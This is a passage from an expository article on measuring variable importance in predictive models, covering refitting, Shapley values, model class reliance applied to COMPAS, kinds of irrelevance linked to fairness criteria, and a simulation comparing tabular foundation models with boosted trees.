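| Refitting loss | 0.0975 and 0.0975 | 0.0975 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
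| Decorrelated or normalised loss | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Undetermined |
| Shapley value or disentangled importance | 1.95 and 1.95 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 2 and 2 |

Disentangled importance takes less computation because it does not require refitting on subsets of the inputs. But its scores divide credit by convention, since the division depends on how the analyst chooses to transform the inputs. Du and colleagues say that the scores do not measure additional predictive value.

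In their comparison of methods, they say that disentangled importance avoids "correlation distortion", a term that Verdinelli and Wasserman also use. Wasserman is an author of both papers, but the papers' standards for distortion differ. Under the conditions that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed, giving 0.45 to an input that the regression function ignores would itself be a distortion.

### Ranges over many good models

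All of these measures give each input one number. Fisher and colleagues argue that one number can be misleading, because many models may predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs. They define a model's reliance on an input as a ratio:

$$\text{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss with the input scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the input intact}}$$

A reliance value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in a chosen family whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model.

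In the two-input example, suppose the noise variance is 1 and we accept any linear model whose loss is within 10% of the best. The best model's reliance on $X_1$ is 3 at every correlation, but the range of reliance among the accepted models differs greatly from one correlation to another.

| Scrambled input | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, uncorrelated with $X_2$ | 2.2 | 3.4 |
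| $X_1$, correlation 0.95 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, correlation 0.95 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The lower end of the range shows whether a good model can do without the input. At a correlation of 0.95 it is 1.0, because a model that uses only $X_2$ is accurate enough to count as good. The upper end shows how heavily a good model might depend on $X_1$, which matters if a sensor might be faulty. $X_2$ has the same range as $X_1$, so testing each input alone would again suggest that both are dispensable. Scrambling them together shows that every good model needs at least one of them.

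Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial model that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The company keeps the model secret, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Fisher and colleagues fitted a broad family of flexible models to predict these scores, and computed how much any accurate model in the family could rely on race and sex. They conclude that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS.

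The argument assumes that at least one of the accurate imitations relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. This assumption is weaker than a guess at COMPAS's formula, because COMPAS itself need not belong to the family, but no one outside the company can check it. The conclusion is also limited, because a factor that is far from dominant can still change some defendants' scores, and even that may be unacceptable in a courtroom.

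*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* uses a similar approach to predict whether people actually reoffend within two years. Race looked important in the best model, but across 350 nearly optimal models its average importance was slightly negative, with a 95% interval that included zero. Age, the least important input in the best model, had moderate and statistically significant importance on average. The inputs were only weakly correlated, so near-copies do not explain these changes.

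Such an average is informative about the prediction problem, but it does not show that a particular model makes no use of race. If a court used the single best model, race would affect that model's predictions regardless of how the other 349 models use it. Computing the full range is also hard. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel models, but they describe the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

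### Five meanings of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues try to sort out these disagreements by asking what a score of zero, which they call null importance, should mean. They add marginal and conditional irrelevance to the functional, risk-based and causal kinds described at the start, and show that most of the five correspond to common definitions of fairness. In the fairness version, the input is a protected attribute such as ethnicity, and the model's prediction replaces the outcome.

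| Kind | An input is irrelevant if | Related fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it alone never changes the prediction | Individual fairness: similar people get similar predictions |
| Marginal | It is unrelated to the outcome when considered alone | Demographic parity: predictions are independent of the attribute |
| Conditional | It says nothing more about the outcome once the other inputs are known | Equalised odds: predictions are independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome |
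| Risk-based | The best model in the family does as well without it | None given |
| Causal | Setting it from outside does not change the outcome's distribution | Counterfactual fairness: changing the attribute would not change the prediction |

When two copies of an input each have a coefficient of one half, each copy is relevant functionally and marginally, but not conditionally or by risk. Magnitude scores and refitting give different answers for these copies because the two methods test for different kinds of irrelevance.

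Some kinds of irrelevance can coincide. Risk-based and conditional irrelevance are the same if the family of models contains the true distribution and the loss function evaluates the whole predicted distribution. Squared error is not enough, because an input that changes only the spread of the outcome does not reduce it. Marginal and causal irrelevance are the same if an experimenter assigns the input at random.

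Under some technical conditions, functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the outcome has no noise and no input is determined by the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a more practical version, because it allows noise that is added to the regression function and independent of the inputs.

In other cases, an input matters in one way but not in another. If an outcome is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip helps predict the outcome alone, but the two together determine it. If a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, the drug is the cause, but adding it to a model that already includes blood pressure does not improve the predictions, so a refitting test would score the drug at zero.

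The fairness comparison is looser than it looks in the table, because equalised odds holds the true outcome fixed while conditional irrelevance holds the other inputs fixed. It still shows how redundancy can hide a problem. If a lender's model ignores ethnicity and uses postcode, ethnicity is functionally irrelevant, but the predictions can still differ between ethnic groups.

Raskutti and colleagues also describe proxy fairness, a test that an input fails if it contains information about the protected attribute that no other input has. Two duplicate proxies would both pass. If postcode and school district reveal ethnicity equally well, neither has exclusive information about it, even though the model can infer ethnicity from either. Testing for proxies one at a time therefore has the same weakness as testing for necessity one input at a time.

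### How well models recover each kind of importance

Even with the right definition, the estimate depends on the model. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a penalised linear regression. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many prediction problems. Given a table of labelled cases, it predicts new ones without changing its weights, so "refitting" it without an input only means deleting that input's column.

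The simulations used normally distributed inputs with known importance. Some inputs came in redundant pairs, some were proxies with no effect of their own, and 60% were irrelevant. The 48 settings combined 200 or 1,000 training cases, 10 or 50 inputs, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs, and four types of outcome. Each setting had 50 repetitions.

They measured marginal importance by how well an input predicts alone, conditional importance by refitting the model without it, and Shapley importance with SAGE. The table gives some of the average results.

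| Importance | Outcome | Measure of success | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nonlinear | Share of relevant inputs identified | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Conditional | Nonlinear | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Conditional | Interactions only | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.73–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Shapley | Nonlinear | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

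The foundation models had a clear advantage for marginal importance, a smaller one for conditional importance, and a negligible one for Shapley importance. They also predicted more accurately than the boosted trees for every type of outcome. This fits the earlier result that errors in importance estimates come mainly from a model's shortfall in predictive accuracy, but better prediction did not always improve the estimates. With 1,000 cases, 50 inputs, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of interactions, the foundation models identified 67% and 57% of the conditionally relevant inputs, while the boosted trees identified 75%.

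Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that the foundation models' advantage in estimating marginal importance may come partly from reusing the settings tuned for all the inputs, which makes boosted trees more likely to overfit when refitted on a single input. When the outcome consisted only of interactions, every input had a true marginal importance of zero, but the absolute scores from the boosted trees added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance. For the foundation models, the totals were 0.07 and 0.32 times the variance.

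The Shapley comparison covered only 10 inputs, and SAGE filled in removed inputs from their true distribution, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. Real tables also contain categories, missing values and more complicated correlations. The results for foundation models are encouraging, but even their rankings of conditional importance were imperfect on clean simulated data.

### Choosing a test

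Someone auditing a model already in use should keep the model fixed and change its inputs in ways that could happen in practice. To test the effect of a possible sensor fault, the auditor can feed in the faulty readings and record how far the output moves. To measure how much the model relies on an input in normal use, the auditor can use conditional resampling, which redraws that input given the values of the others. This avoids impossible combinations but understates reliance on information that other inputs also carry. A coefficient or response curve shows the full effect of changing one input alone. If the model is secret, the range of results across accurate imitations of it may be the best available evidence.

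Before dropping a costly measurement, the analyst needs to refit the model without it and retune the settings. The refitted model is used to estimate the loss in predictive performance, with its uncertainty, both overall and in the rare cases where the measurement might matter most. After each removal, the remaining measurements need testing again. To judge whether one cheap test could replace all the others, the analyst needs its marginal importance.

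In scientific work, researchers first have to say which kind of irrelevance they mean. A conditional test can show that a gene predicts a disease beyond the other measured genes, but a result of zero may only mean that a neighbouring gene carries the same signal or that the data include a later step in the same causal chain. Claims about causes need a randomised experiment or explicit causal assumptions. When several measurements record the same thing, it is usually clearer to test them as a group and to use Shapley values only if the credit has to be divided among them.

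To find hidden redundancy, the analyst has to remove several inputs or components together. The usual sign is a loss in performance well above the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Adding correlated inputs to the removed group one at a time helps to locate the substitutes. In a neural network, conditional co-ablation serves a similar purpose once the main attention heads are known. A continuous measure, such as squared error or a logit margin, is safer here than accuracy.
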